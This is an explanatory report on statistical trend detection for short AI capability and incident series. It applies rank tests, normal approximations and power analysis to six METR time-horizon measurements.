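# Detecting trends in short, noisy series of AI capability and incident measurements

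## What a short series of AI measurements can be asked

Trend detection is the statistical problem of deciding whether measurements rise or fall over time by more than chance would explain. Records of AI capability and AI harm are short. Developers release a few major models a year, evaluators test some of them, and an incident database adds one total each year, so a claim about the direction of the whole field may rest on six or ten numbers. A short series here means about three to fifteen measurements in time order. Each measurement also contains noise, which is variation unrelated to change over time, such as chance differences in which tasks an evaluator picked.

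Readers of such a series tend to conflate four questions: whether there is a trend, how steep it is, whether its speed has changed, and where it will lead. Each needs more data or stronger assumptions than the one before. Six points can help establish a trend's direction, but predicting where it will lead requires an assumption about how the future will resemble the past, however many points there are.

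### Three kinds of record

The best-known capability series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure it uses, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can run unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

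METR (2026) released the current version of its test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks METR pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates, and these dominate at the top of the range, where only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

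p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR computes the 95% interval by redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random, refitting the curve each time, and keeping the middle 95% of the results. About a thousand runs yield one point in a capability series, and the January release had 14 points.

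A capability index gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers far more models than METR does. Epoch AI draws its trend lines using only the models that set a record on release: 10 conventional models and 13 "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without an uncertainty interval, which suggests that these two models fix the scale. Epoch AI reports a gain of 14 points a year for reasoning models, which is seven tenths of the gap between those two scores. The index does not provide a way to convert points into hours of work.

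Incident counts are the third kind. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) has one total per year from 2012 to 2024, or 13 points. The totals come from the AI Incident Database, which depends on media reports and revises past years. They have no uncertainty intervals, although yearly counts would vary by chance even if the underlying rate stayed constant.

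### The worked series

Six of METR's January values serve as the example from here on. Epoch AI's model list supplies the release dates.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 |
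| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

These six models were picked from a longer table, and a different pick would give somewhat different answers. The values also predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The points in the table are unevenly spaced: 713 days separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other four models arrive within the next 273. The table also has one inversion, a pair in which the later value is lower, because Claude Opus 4 came out after o3 and scored below it. Their intervals overlap so heavily that the inversion may be noise. In a note for METR on the limitations of time horizons, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors asks readers to take the error bars literally. On the older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes,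 and the author says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The measure has since become hard to apply to the strongest models. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, with few tasks left that the strongest models could not do. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction, more than twice the last value in the table. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks.

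In METR's broader update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities still follow an exponential path, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. For example, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. For trend detection, the change of tasks matters as much as the scores, because horizons from different suites do not automatically belong to the same series. This is a good reason to stay with six values from a single suite.

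### Four questions and one doubtful value

Suppose that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 minutes, the bottom of METR's interval, instead of 320, and that the other five values are right. The table below gives a crude answer to each question with this pessimistic value and with 320, using only the first model, the last model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compute speeds. Later sections replace these shortcuts with proper estimators.

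| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes | Claude Opus 4.5 at 170 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a trend? (pairs in which the later model scores higher) | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| How steep is it? (doubling time, first model to last) | 151 days | 176 days |
| Has its speed changed? (doubling time before and after Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 174 days, then 113 | 174 days, then 182 |
| Where will it lead? (date of a 167-hour horizon at the later speed) | June 2027 | October 2028 |

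The trend's direction hardly changes. The doubling time, meaning the time a fitted exponential trend takes to double, lengthens by a sixth. A clear acceleration becomes a slight slowdown, and the forecast date moves 16 months later. However, because models tend to fail on the same tasks, the error in comparisons between them is somewhat smaller than their separate intervals imply, according to METR's note.

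Sensitivity grows because each question uses more of the data. Direction depends only on order, so it stays the same when minutes are converted to hours or logarithms. Steepness depends on the dates, the sizes of the gaps and the choice of scale, which is disputed here. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found difficulty nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The largest jump in the worked series, a factor of 17 from GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), crosses most of that flat stretch, so it looks bigger in minutes than in difficulty.

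Testing whether the speed has changed requires two slopes and a date that separates them, which splits an already short series in two. In the worked series, the slope before Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on only two points, which is too few to measure scatter around the line. The estimated speed also depends on the start date. METR's January release gives a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The 131-day figure has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, and the 89-day figure has none.

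The same question now matters a good deal outside statistics. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI has sped up research at Anthropic, an AI developer. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes the assessment's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can check only part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

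A forecast needs all of this plus an assumption about the shape of the curve beyond its last point, which the series cannot supply. METR's original extrapolation, from a doubling every six to seven months, reached 167 working hours (about a month of work) in 2030, years later than either date in the table above. METR's note also describes a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project that includes a parameter for how much easier each successive doubling gets. Changing that parameter alone moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on it. A forecast can also be right about the benchmark but wrong about how well AI does real work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated horizons greatly exceed what OpenAI and Google report from real tasks inside their companies. If he is right, more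 points on METR's chart would not close the gap, because they would measure benchmark performance rather than performance on those tasks.

### The vocabulary of a test

A statistical test for a trend starts from the null hypothesis that there is no trend, meaning that the six horizons were equally likely to occur in any order. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

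A deliberately simple test treats it as a sign of a trend if the newest model has the highest value, as Claude Opus 4.5 does. If all orders are equally likely, the highest of six values comes last one time in six, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Researchers usually fix a significance level beforehand, most often 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis only when the p-value is no higher than that, so this test does not reject it. This is hardly evidence that there is no trend, because the test looks at only one position and ignores nearly everything else in the table. The 0.17 is the probability that data with no pattern would produce this result, not the probability that there is no trend.

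The p-value of 1/6 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. A two-sided test would treat the newest model having the lowest value as equally extreme, which would double the p-value to 1/3. A one-sided test is fair if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the data. A researcher who chooses it to match the chart halves the p-value without justification.

That calculation used only the ranks of the horizons, which are their positions when sorted from lowest to highest. For the worked series in time order, the ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6. Methods of this kind are called nonparametric because they do not assume, as parametric methods do, that the data follow a formula with a few unknown numbers. Epoch AI, for instance, uses a parametric method that fits a straight line to record-setting models and describes the scatter around it with Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped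 curve with heavy tails. This gives a rate in points per year and a band for the next model, neither of which ranks can provide. However, it requires an assumption about the shape of the errors, and six data points, or even thirteen, are too few to check that assumption properly.

Statisticians call a rank test distribution-free because its p-value holds whatever shape the errors have. Even if the errors are lopsided or include occasional extreme values, the highest of six points has a one in six chance of coming last when the null hypothesis is true. This assumes that the points are independent, so that the error in one doesn't help predict the error in another, or at least exchangeable, which means that every ordering is equally likely under the null hypothesis.

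AI series may not meet this assumption. An error that raises all six horizons by the same factor doesn't matter, because it leaves their order unchanged. Errors that neighbouring models share are more serious. If consecutive releases have similar training and so do well on the same few tasks, their values will drift up or down together, which can look like a trend. Selection can also violate the assumption. A frontier series keeps only models that set a new record when released, so the newest model has the highest value with probability one, rather than the one in six that the assumption implies.

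## Rank tests for trend and the smallest p-value they can give

The simple test in the previous section used only the position of the highest value, while the Mann–Kendall test compares every measurement with every later one. It is based on a measure of the agreement between two rankings that Maurice Kendall published in 1938. In *Nonparametric Tests Against Trend*, Mann (1945) turned this measure into a test for trend by using the order in time as one of the two rankings (*Extending the Mann-Kendall test to allow for measurement uncertainty*, 2021).

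Much of the practical advice on the test comes from pollution monitoring, where records also have gaps, skewed errors and readings outside the measurable range. Methods designed for long series are little help with such records. Gilbert (1987), in *Statistical Methods for Environmental Pollution Monitoring*, says that Box–Jenkins models, a standard family for time series, need at least 50 and preferably 100 roughly evenly spaced measurements. No AI capability series in this report has close to 50.

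### Scoring the pairs

The calculation starts with the values in time order, x₁ to xₙ, which form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair scores +1 if the later value is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the two are equal. The test statistic S is the total:

S = Σ sgn(xⱼ − xᵢ), over all pairs in which i comes before j

Here sgn is the sign of the difference. If no values are equal, S is the number of pairs minus twice the number of inversions, because each inversion replaces a +1 with a −1. Dividing S by the number of pairs gives Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for one that always rises.

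In the worked series, all five later models beat GPT-4, which adds 5 to S. All four models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it, which adds 4. o3 adds 1, because Claude Opus 4 scored lower and the two models after that scored higher. Claude Opus 4 adds 2 and GPT-5 adds 1. The total is S = 13 out of a possible 15, so tau is 0.87.

### The exact null distribution

To judge whether 13 is surprisingly high, one has to know what values of S chance alone would produce. Under the null hypothesis every ordering of the values is equally likely, so for a short series it is possible to list them all. Three values have six orderings:

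| Ranks in time order | Inversions | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | −3 |

Only one of the six possible orderings of three values gives S = 3, so a series of three rising values has a one-sided p-value of 1/6 and a two-sided p-value of 2/6, or 0.33.

A quick way to count the inversions in the 24 orderings of four values is to insert a new highest value into each ordering of three. Placing it last adds no inversions, third adds one, second adds two and first adds three. Doing this for all six rows of the table gives 1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3 and 1 orderings with zero to six inversions, respectively. Repeating the step gives the counts for five values, then six, and so on.

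Gilbert gives the example of the measurements 10, 15, 14 and 20, which have one inversion, so S is 4. Of the 24 possible orderings, one has no inversions and three have one, so the one-sided p-value is 4/24, or 0.167. A second series, 18, 20, 23 and 35, has no inversions and a one-sided p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. Gilbert uses a one-sided significance level of 10% and finds an upward trend only in the second series. Neither series would show a significant trend in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

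These p-values are exact because they come from counting every possible ordering. Six values have 720 orderings. One has no inversions, and five have exactly one, each made by swapping two neighbouring values in the fully ascending order. Six orderings therefore show at least as strong an upward trend as the worked series. Another six show at least as strong a downward trend, so the two-sided p-value is 12/720, or 0.017, and the upward trend is significant at the 5% level. A one-sided test, if chosen before seeing the data, would give 0.008.

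### The floor on the p-value

A series in perfect order is the most extreme result possible. Only one of the n! possible orderings rises throughout and one falls throughout, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The table gives this minimum p-value and the most inversions a series can contain and still show a significant trend at the two-sided 5% level.

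| Points | Pairs | Smallest possible p | Most inversions that pass | p at that number | p with one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | cannot pass | – | – |
| 4 | 6 | 0.083 | cannot pass | – | – |
| 5 | 10 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.00005 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.000006 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
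| 10 | 45 | 0.0000006 | 11 | 0.047 | 0.073 |

With three or four models, a rank test for trend cannot produce a significant two-sided result at the 5% level, whatever the data. Even if each of four models had ten times the time horizon of the one before, the p-value would be 0.083. A non-significant result from so few models is therefore not evidence that progress has stalled.

The possible p-values are also far apart. With six points, none lies between 0.017 and 0.056, so a researcher who sets the level at 5% accepts a false-alarm rate of only 1.7%. With four points, the rate is zero. Tests this strict often miss real trends, as the next section discusses.

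One swapped pair can therefore determine whether the result is significant. If Claude Opus 4.5 is placed at 170 minutes, the bottom of its interval, the series has two inversions. Tau drops only from 0.87 to 0.73, but the p-value rises from 0.017 to 0.056, so the result is no longer significant at 5%. The evidence is somewhat weaker, but much less so than the change from "significant" to "not significant" suggests. Reporting the number of inversions and the exact p-value is better than reporting only whether the result is significant.

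The six models kept the same ranks when METR changed its task suite. On the older suite, their horizons were 5.4, 56, 94, 86, 138 and 289 minutes. The new suite lowered GPT-4's value by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, but on both suites the only inversion is o3 above Claude Opus 4, so S is 13 and p is 0.017. By contrast, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two estimates use slightly different sets of models.

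That single inversion may depend on which evaluation software METR used. When METR reran o3 on the old tasks with its new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, below the 86 minutes that Claude Opus 4 scored with the old software. METR did not publish a rerun of Claude Opus 4 on those tasks, so the two scores are not directly comparable. If the two models did swap ranks, the series would be in perfect order and p would be 0.003.

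A very small p-value can also be an artefact of how the series was built. A frontier series keeps only the models that set a record, so it always gives the smallest p-value the test allows. For 13 models that is about 3 in 10 billion, but this p-value doesn't measure how often new models improve on old ones.

### The normal approximation

Counting orderings becomes laborious as a series grows, so for longer ones statisticians replace the exact distribution with a normal curve. Under the null hypothesis S averages zero, and without ties its variance is

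Var(S) = n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18

A positive S then gives the standardised value

Z = (S − 1)/√Var(S)

For a negative S, the numerator is S + 1. This adjustment of 1, called a continuity correction, is needed because S changes in steps of two while the normal curve is continuous. For the worked series, the variance is 6 × 5 × 17/18, or 28.3, and its square root is 5.32. Z is therefore 12/5.32, or 2.25, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.024, compared with the exact 0.017.

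| Series | Exact p | Normal, with correction | Normal, without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points, no inversions | 0.083 | 0.089 | 0.042 |
| 5 points, no inversions | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 6 points, one inversion | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| 6 points, no inversions | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 10 points, 11 inversions | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.040 |

With the correction, the approximation gives p-values that are too large in all five cases, and three times too large for six points in perfect order. Without it, four rising points get a p-value of 0.042, half the smallest value the exact test can give for four points. Software that omits the correction can therefore report a significant trend in a series too short for the exact test to find one at the same level.

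There is no agreed series length at which to switch from exact tables to the normal approximation. According to Gilbert, Kendall considered the approximation adequate from about ten points unless there are many ties, but Gilbert's own procedure uses exact tables up to 40. The sampling software documented in *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), uses a table up to 10 points and the approximation beyond that. The *Unified Guidance*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 manual on groundwater statistics, also gives 10 as the limit in its instructions for the test, but its summary chapter gives 20.

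Some programs appear to use the normal approximation even for short series. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, lists a Mann–Kendall function that takes only the data as input and returns Z, the variance and a p-value, which suggests that it never computes an exact p-value. Anyone who runs the test on six models should therefore say which method produced the p-value. For the worked series, the normal approximation gives 0.024 and the exact method gives 0.017.

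The standardised value, Z, also shows why tau alone is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The EPA manual tests 23 sulfate measurements and finds S = 194, which gives a tau of 0.77. This is lower than the 0.87 for the six models in the worked series, but Z is 5.11, more than twice the models' 2.25, because such strong agreement is much less likely to arise by chance across 253 pairs than across 15.

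### Ties at 0% and 100%

Two models rarely have exactly the same time horizon, but they often have the same benchmark score, and each tied pair adds 0 to S. For example, several early models may score 0% on a hard benchmark, and several recent models may score 100% on an old one.

If three models in a row score 0% and the next three score 100%, nine pairs rise and six tie, so S is 9. Swapping two models with equal scores changes nothing, so there are only 720/(3! × 3!) = 20 distinct orderings. The observed ordering has the highest S of the 20, and its two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The test therefore cannot reach the 5% level with these six models, even though scores rose from 0% to 100%. If the last three had scored 12%, 55% and 100% instead, there would be 120 distinct orderings and p would be 0.017. In general, the smallest possible p-value for a series with ties is 2/n! multiplied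 by the factorial of the size of each tied group.

The normal approximation handles ties by subtracting t(t − 1)(2t + 5) for each group of t equal values before dividing by 18. In the example with three zeros and three perfect scores, this gives a p-value of 0.081, below the exact value of 0.10.

Printed tables are less safe because they assume there are no ties. With ties, S can take values that aren't in the table, and PNNL's program then uses the next listed value farther from zero. For example, six scores that rise throughout except for one tied pair give an S of 14. The table for six points has no entry for 14, so the program would use 15 and give a two-sided p-value of 0.003. Counting all the distinct orderings gives 0.006. This full count is best for short series with ties, and a computer finishes it instantly.

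Models with tied scores may still differ in ability. Two models that both score 100% on a benchmark, for example, may differ on harder tasks. Groundwater analysts have the same problem with concentrations too low for the laboratory to detect. The EPA manual scores pairs of such readings as 0 but calls this an imperfect remedy, since it is usually impossible to know whether the true concentrations are equal. METR's notice that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable creates a similar case. A cautious analyst would score two models above 16 hours as a tie, but still count both as higher than a model at 12 hours.

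Dates can also tie. Gilbert gives pairs from the same time period a score of 0, whatever their values. In the worked series, o3 and Claude Opus 4 came out 36 days apart in the same quarter of 2025. Dating models by quarter would drop that pair, which is the only inversion. The other 14 pairs all rise, so p falls from 0.017 to 4/720, or 0.006. The time unit alone can change p, so the analyst should choose it before looking at the scores.

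### Spearman's rho and the Cox–Stuart test

Spearman's rank correlation, rho, measures how far each value's rank is from its position in time. If d is that difference for one point, then without ties

rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

In the worked series only o3 and Claude Opus 4 are out of place, by one position each, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and rho is 0.94. Only the perfect ordering and the five single swaps of neighbours give a rho at least this high, so the exact two-sided p-value is again 12/720, or 0.017. The smallest possible p-value is also the same as for Mann–Kendall, since only one ordering gives a rho of 1.

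The two tests can disagree on messier series. Because Spearman's rho squares the rank differences, one value that is two places out counts for more than two values that are each one place out. With Claude Opus 4.5 at 170 minutes, the ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5, with two separate swaps of neighbours. Spearman's test gives a p-value of 0.033 and Mann–Kendall gives 0.056. A researcher who ran both could pick whichever suited the argument, so it is better to choose the test before seeing the results. There is little reason to prefer either one for capability series in general.

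A common shortcut for Spearman's test is inaccurate on short series. It converts rho into a t statistic, as for an ordinary correlation, which gives a p-value of 0.005 instead of 0.017 for the worked series. For any series in perfect order, the t statistic is infinite and the p-value is zero, even with only three points.

David Cox and Alan Stuart proposed a simpler test in 1955. It splits the series in half and compares each value in the first half with the value in the same position in the second half. If there is no trend, the later value in each pair is as likely to be higher as lower. The worked series has three pairs: GPT-4 with Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GPT-5, and o3 with Claude Opus 4.5. All three rise, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25.

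With six points, the smallest two-sided p-value the Cox–Stuart test can give is 0.25. Even a series that rises at every step needs 12 points, which make six pairs, to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. With 13 annual incident totals, the test would drop the middle year and detect a rise only if all six remaining comparisons were increases. The test is easy to explain, but it discards most of the comparisons in the data (12 of 15 in the worked series), and a short series has few to begin with.

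### Order without size

Taking logarithms doesn't change which of two positive numbers is larger, so S, rho and the Cox–Stuart count stay the same. This is an advantage for time horizons, whose proper scale is disputed.

The p-value from an ordinary linear regression against release date, by contrast, depends on the scale. The two-sided p-value for the slope is 0.07 when the line is fitted to the six horizons in minutes and 0.0001 when it is fitted to their logarithms. The logarithmic fit is probably the better description, since the points lie much closer to its line, but its p-value relies on normally distributed errors, and six points are too few to check that assumption. The Mann–Kendall test gives a p-value of 0.017 on either scale.

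The test ignores how large each step is. The horizons 100, 101, 103, 102, 104 and 105 minutes have the same ranks as the worked series and so the same p-value, although they rise by 5% in total while the real ones rise 91-fold. The horizons 3.5, 3.6, 3.8, 3.7, 300 and 320 minutes also have the same ranks and p-value, although nearly all their growth comes in one step. The test also ignores the time between releases, so it treats the 713 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same as the 36 days between o3 and Claude Opus 4.

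A significant result therefore supports only the claim that later models tend to score higher, not that the growth is fast, steady or exponential. *Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Determining the Effectiveness of Natural Attenuation* (2011), an appendix to the building and safety rules in the Wisconsin Administrative Code, states that the test cannot determine how quickly concentrations change. According to the EPA manual, even a modest slope will differ significantly from zero in a large enough sample. To estimate the rate, the manual pairs the test with the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points.

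A result that is not significant can come from a series that changed but did not move in one direction. PNNL's documentation defines the trend being tested for as monotone, meaning that the values consistently rise or consistently fall. A series with ranks 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2 rises and then falls. It has six inversions, an S of 3 and a p-value of 0.72, although most people looking at the chart would see a change.

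### How many points official guidance asks for

Among the environmental sources, the Wisconsin appendix allows the test from four rounds of sampling, and PNNL's program treats four samples as the fewest the test can analyse. PNNL gives no reason, but a possible reason is that four points is the shortest series that can pass a one-sided test at 5%. Four points in perfect order give a p-value of 0.042, while the lowest possible one-sided p-value with three points is 0.167.

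The minimum of four thus makes sense for a one-sided test, but users may not realise they are running one. EarthSoft's *Mann-Kendall Tests*, the documentation for a commercial environmental database, gives the critical values that its software applies to fewer than ten samples. Four samples reach "95% confidence" when S is 6, meaning they are in perfect order. This is correct for a one-sided test, but the two-sided p-value is 0.083. An analyst who applied the rule to four AI models and reported significance at 5%, without saying that the test was one-sided, would overstate the evidence for a trend.

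The EPA manual's section on the Mann–Kendall test gives no minimum number of measurements. The manual says linear regression generally needs 8 to 10, chiefly because the analyst must estimate the scatter around the line from the same data. That figure does not apply to a rank test, which needs no such estimate because its null distribution comes from counting orderings. The worked series is too short for regression by the manual's standard, but the exact rank test is still valid.

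The exact test still assumes independent points, and PNNL advises leaving enough time between samples that one measurement does not influence the next. Groundwater engineers can do this by sampling a well less often, but AI evaluators have no equivalent, because results from models that share training methods or tasks remain dependent however far apart they are measured.

Six points is a sensible minimum for a two-sided test at 5% on an AI series. Five points can reach significance only in perfect order, and two close releases are quite likely to be out of order even when the field is advancing quickly. Six points can still reach significance with one such inversion, and seven with up to three. PNNL's documentation also cites the hydrologists Hirsch, Slack and Smith, who cautioned in 1982 that the test works best as an exploratory tool for finding the monitoring stations where changes are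 significant or large.

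## How often a short series hides a real trend

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real trend of a given size. With a power of 0.25, three out of four series that contain the trend would come out as "not significant". Researchers often aim for a power of 0.8. For a rank test, power depends on the number of points, the significance level, and how far the true value rises from one point to the next compared with the noise, which is usually measured by its standard deviation. If errors are normally distributed, about two thirds of measurements fall within one standard deviation of the true value.

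### Five models in perfect order

Five points can reach the two-sided 5% level only if they have no inversions. Suppose that the true value rises by d standard deviations with each model generation, and that every measurement has an independent normal error. The difference between two neighbouring measurements then averages d and has a standard deviation of √2, because it contains two errors. The probability that a neighbouring pair is in the right order is therefore

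P(in order) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For d = 1, this is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. A series in perfect order needs all four neighbouring pairs to be in order, and if the pairs were independent the probability of that would be 0.76⁴, or 0.33.

The differences between successive models' scores are not independent, because neighbouring pairs share a model. If luck raises the third model's score, that model is more likely to beat the second, and the fourth is less likely to beat it. The two differences therefore have a correlation of −0.5. With normal errors, negative correlation makes it less likely that all the differences are positive, so 0.33 is an upper bound on the power. Numerical integration gives a power of 0.25.

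| True rise per generation (standard deviations) | Bound for 5 points | Power with 5 points | Power with 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

When the trend rises by one standard deviation per generation, adding a sixth model doubles the power, mainly because a six-point series can pass the test with one pair of points out of order. To reach a power of 0.8, the rise must be about 2.3 standard deviations per generation with five models and about 1.4 with six.

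### What simulations of longer series found

Hydrologists have studied the power of these tests with Monte Carlo simulation, generating many artificial series with a known trend and counting how often the test finds it. *Power of the Mann–Kendall and Spearman's rho tests for detecting monotonic trends* (Yue, Pilon and Cavadias, 2002) showed that power depends on the significance level, the size of the trend, the length of the series and the amount of variation. The simulated series had 10 to 100 points, according to *The Power of Statistical Tests for Trend Detection* (Önöz and Bayazit, 2003). The Mann–Kendall and Spearman tests gave almost identical results, so switching between them is unlikely to raise power much.

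Wang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluation of the Power of the Mann-Kendall Test for Detecting Monotonic Trends*, simulated 1,000 series for each combination of slope and noise, at lengths of 50, 100, 200 and 400 points. They estimated the slope above which the Mann-Kendall test found the trend at least 95% of the time. With 50 points, that slope was 0.036 standard deviations per step, or a rise of 1.8 standard deviations over the whole series. With 100, 200 and 400 points, it was 0.012, 0.0044 and 0.0016. Each doubling of the length let the test find a slope about a third as steep.

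These results don't carry over to five models. The slopes Wang and colleagues found shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the series length raised to the power 1.5. Extended to five points, this pattern would predict 95% power at about 1.1 standard deviations per step, but at that slope the bound for perfect order is below 0.4. The pattern fails because a five-point series has so few possible p-values.

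In the same simulations, when each error had a correlation of 0.3 with the one before, the test reported a trend in about 15% of series that had none, instead of 5%. But positive correlation made the test less likely to detect trends steep enough to be found easily.

To improve power, Wang and colleagues suggest waiting for more data or raising the significance level, for instance from 5% to 10%. With five points, a series with one inversion has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, so it is significant at 10% but not at 5%. Raising the level therefore increases power from 0.25 to 0.66 for a trend of one standard deviation per generation, but it also increases the false-alarm rate from 1.7% to 8.3%. A one-sided 5% test for a rise counts the same rising series as significant, so it has the same power.

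### When regression does better

Linear regression uses the sizes of the differences between measurements as well as their direction. If errors are normal and the true trend is a straight line, it has much more power than Mann–Kendall on very short series. For a trend of one standard deviation per generation, a two-sided 5% test of the regression slope has a power of 0.57 with five points and 0.87 with six, compared with 0.25 and 0.52 for Mann–Kendall. Part of the difference at five points is because Mann–Kendall has a false-alarm rate of only 1.7% there, while regression has the full 5%.

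With 50 points, regression's advantage over the Mann–Kendall test almost disappears. Önöz and Bayazit generated 2,000 series of that length for each of several error distributions and found regression only slightly more powerful when errors were normal. Mann–Kendall was more powerful when errors were skewed. For the most skewed distribution, whose long upper tail occasionally produces very high values, regression had as little as half the power of Mann–Kendall.

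The two tests also mostly agreed on real data. Among 107 Turkish river-flow records of 25 to 65 years, both detected a trend in 29, and each detected one in two more records where the other did not.

A rank test has the same false-alarm rate whatever the distribution of the errors, but its power still depends on the distribution's shape. Yue and colleagues reported especially low power for lognormal errors, whose logarithms are normally distributed. Önöz and Bayazit repeated the experiment and found that power for lognormal errors was similar to power for other distributions with the same skewness.

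Regression has more power if its assumptions hold, but five or six AI models are too few to check them. The rank test's advantage with heavy tails was found in series ten times as long, and in a five-point series a single large error can break the perfect order that the test requires. An analyst with good reason to expect roughly exponential growth should probably fit a regression to the logarithms and also report the rank test.

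### How many years an animal population needs

Ecologists face a similar problem when they try to tell whether a species is declining. White (2019), in *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, examined every possible run of consecutive years in 822 vertebrate population records, each at least 35 years long. For each run length, White calculated the share of runs with a significant regression slope, then found the shortest length at which that share reached 80%.

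Detecting a trend took an average of 15.9 years of data. About 72% of the populations needed at least 10 years, and 30.7% needed at least 20. Because the time needed varied so widely, White advises against any fixed minimum. The strength of the trend, the variability of the population and the correlation between successive years together explained about three quarters of this variation, while generation length and other life-history traits explained very little.

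The 16-year figure can't be applied directly to AI because most of the records were of birds, the overlapping runs were not independent, and the method tested only for linear trends. But the figure does show how badly a researcher can misjudge the length needed by copying a rule from another series. White also cites an earlier analysis of grey whales, in which 11 years of counts were enough to determine the species' status, eight years before officials decided to remove it from the endangered list.

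### Significant slopes that are too steep

Low power also distorts the slope estimates that reach significance. When the true slope is small compared with its standard error (the typical error in the estimate), only an unusually high estimate can pass the test. Researchers who report only significant slopes will therefore tend to report slopes that are too steep.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect the exaggeration ratio. For a normally distributed estimate, the ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. A true effect two standard errors from zero has 50% power and, by the same calculation, an exaggeration ratio of 1.4. At one standard error, power is 17% and the ratio is 2.5. If a slope were overstated by a factor of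 2.5, a true doubling time of 250 days would be reported as 100 days.

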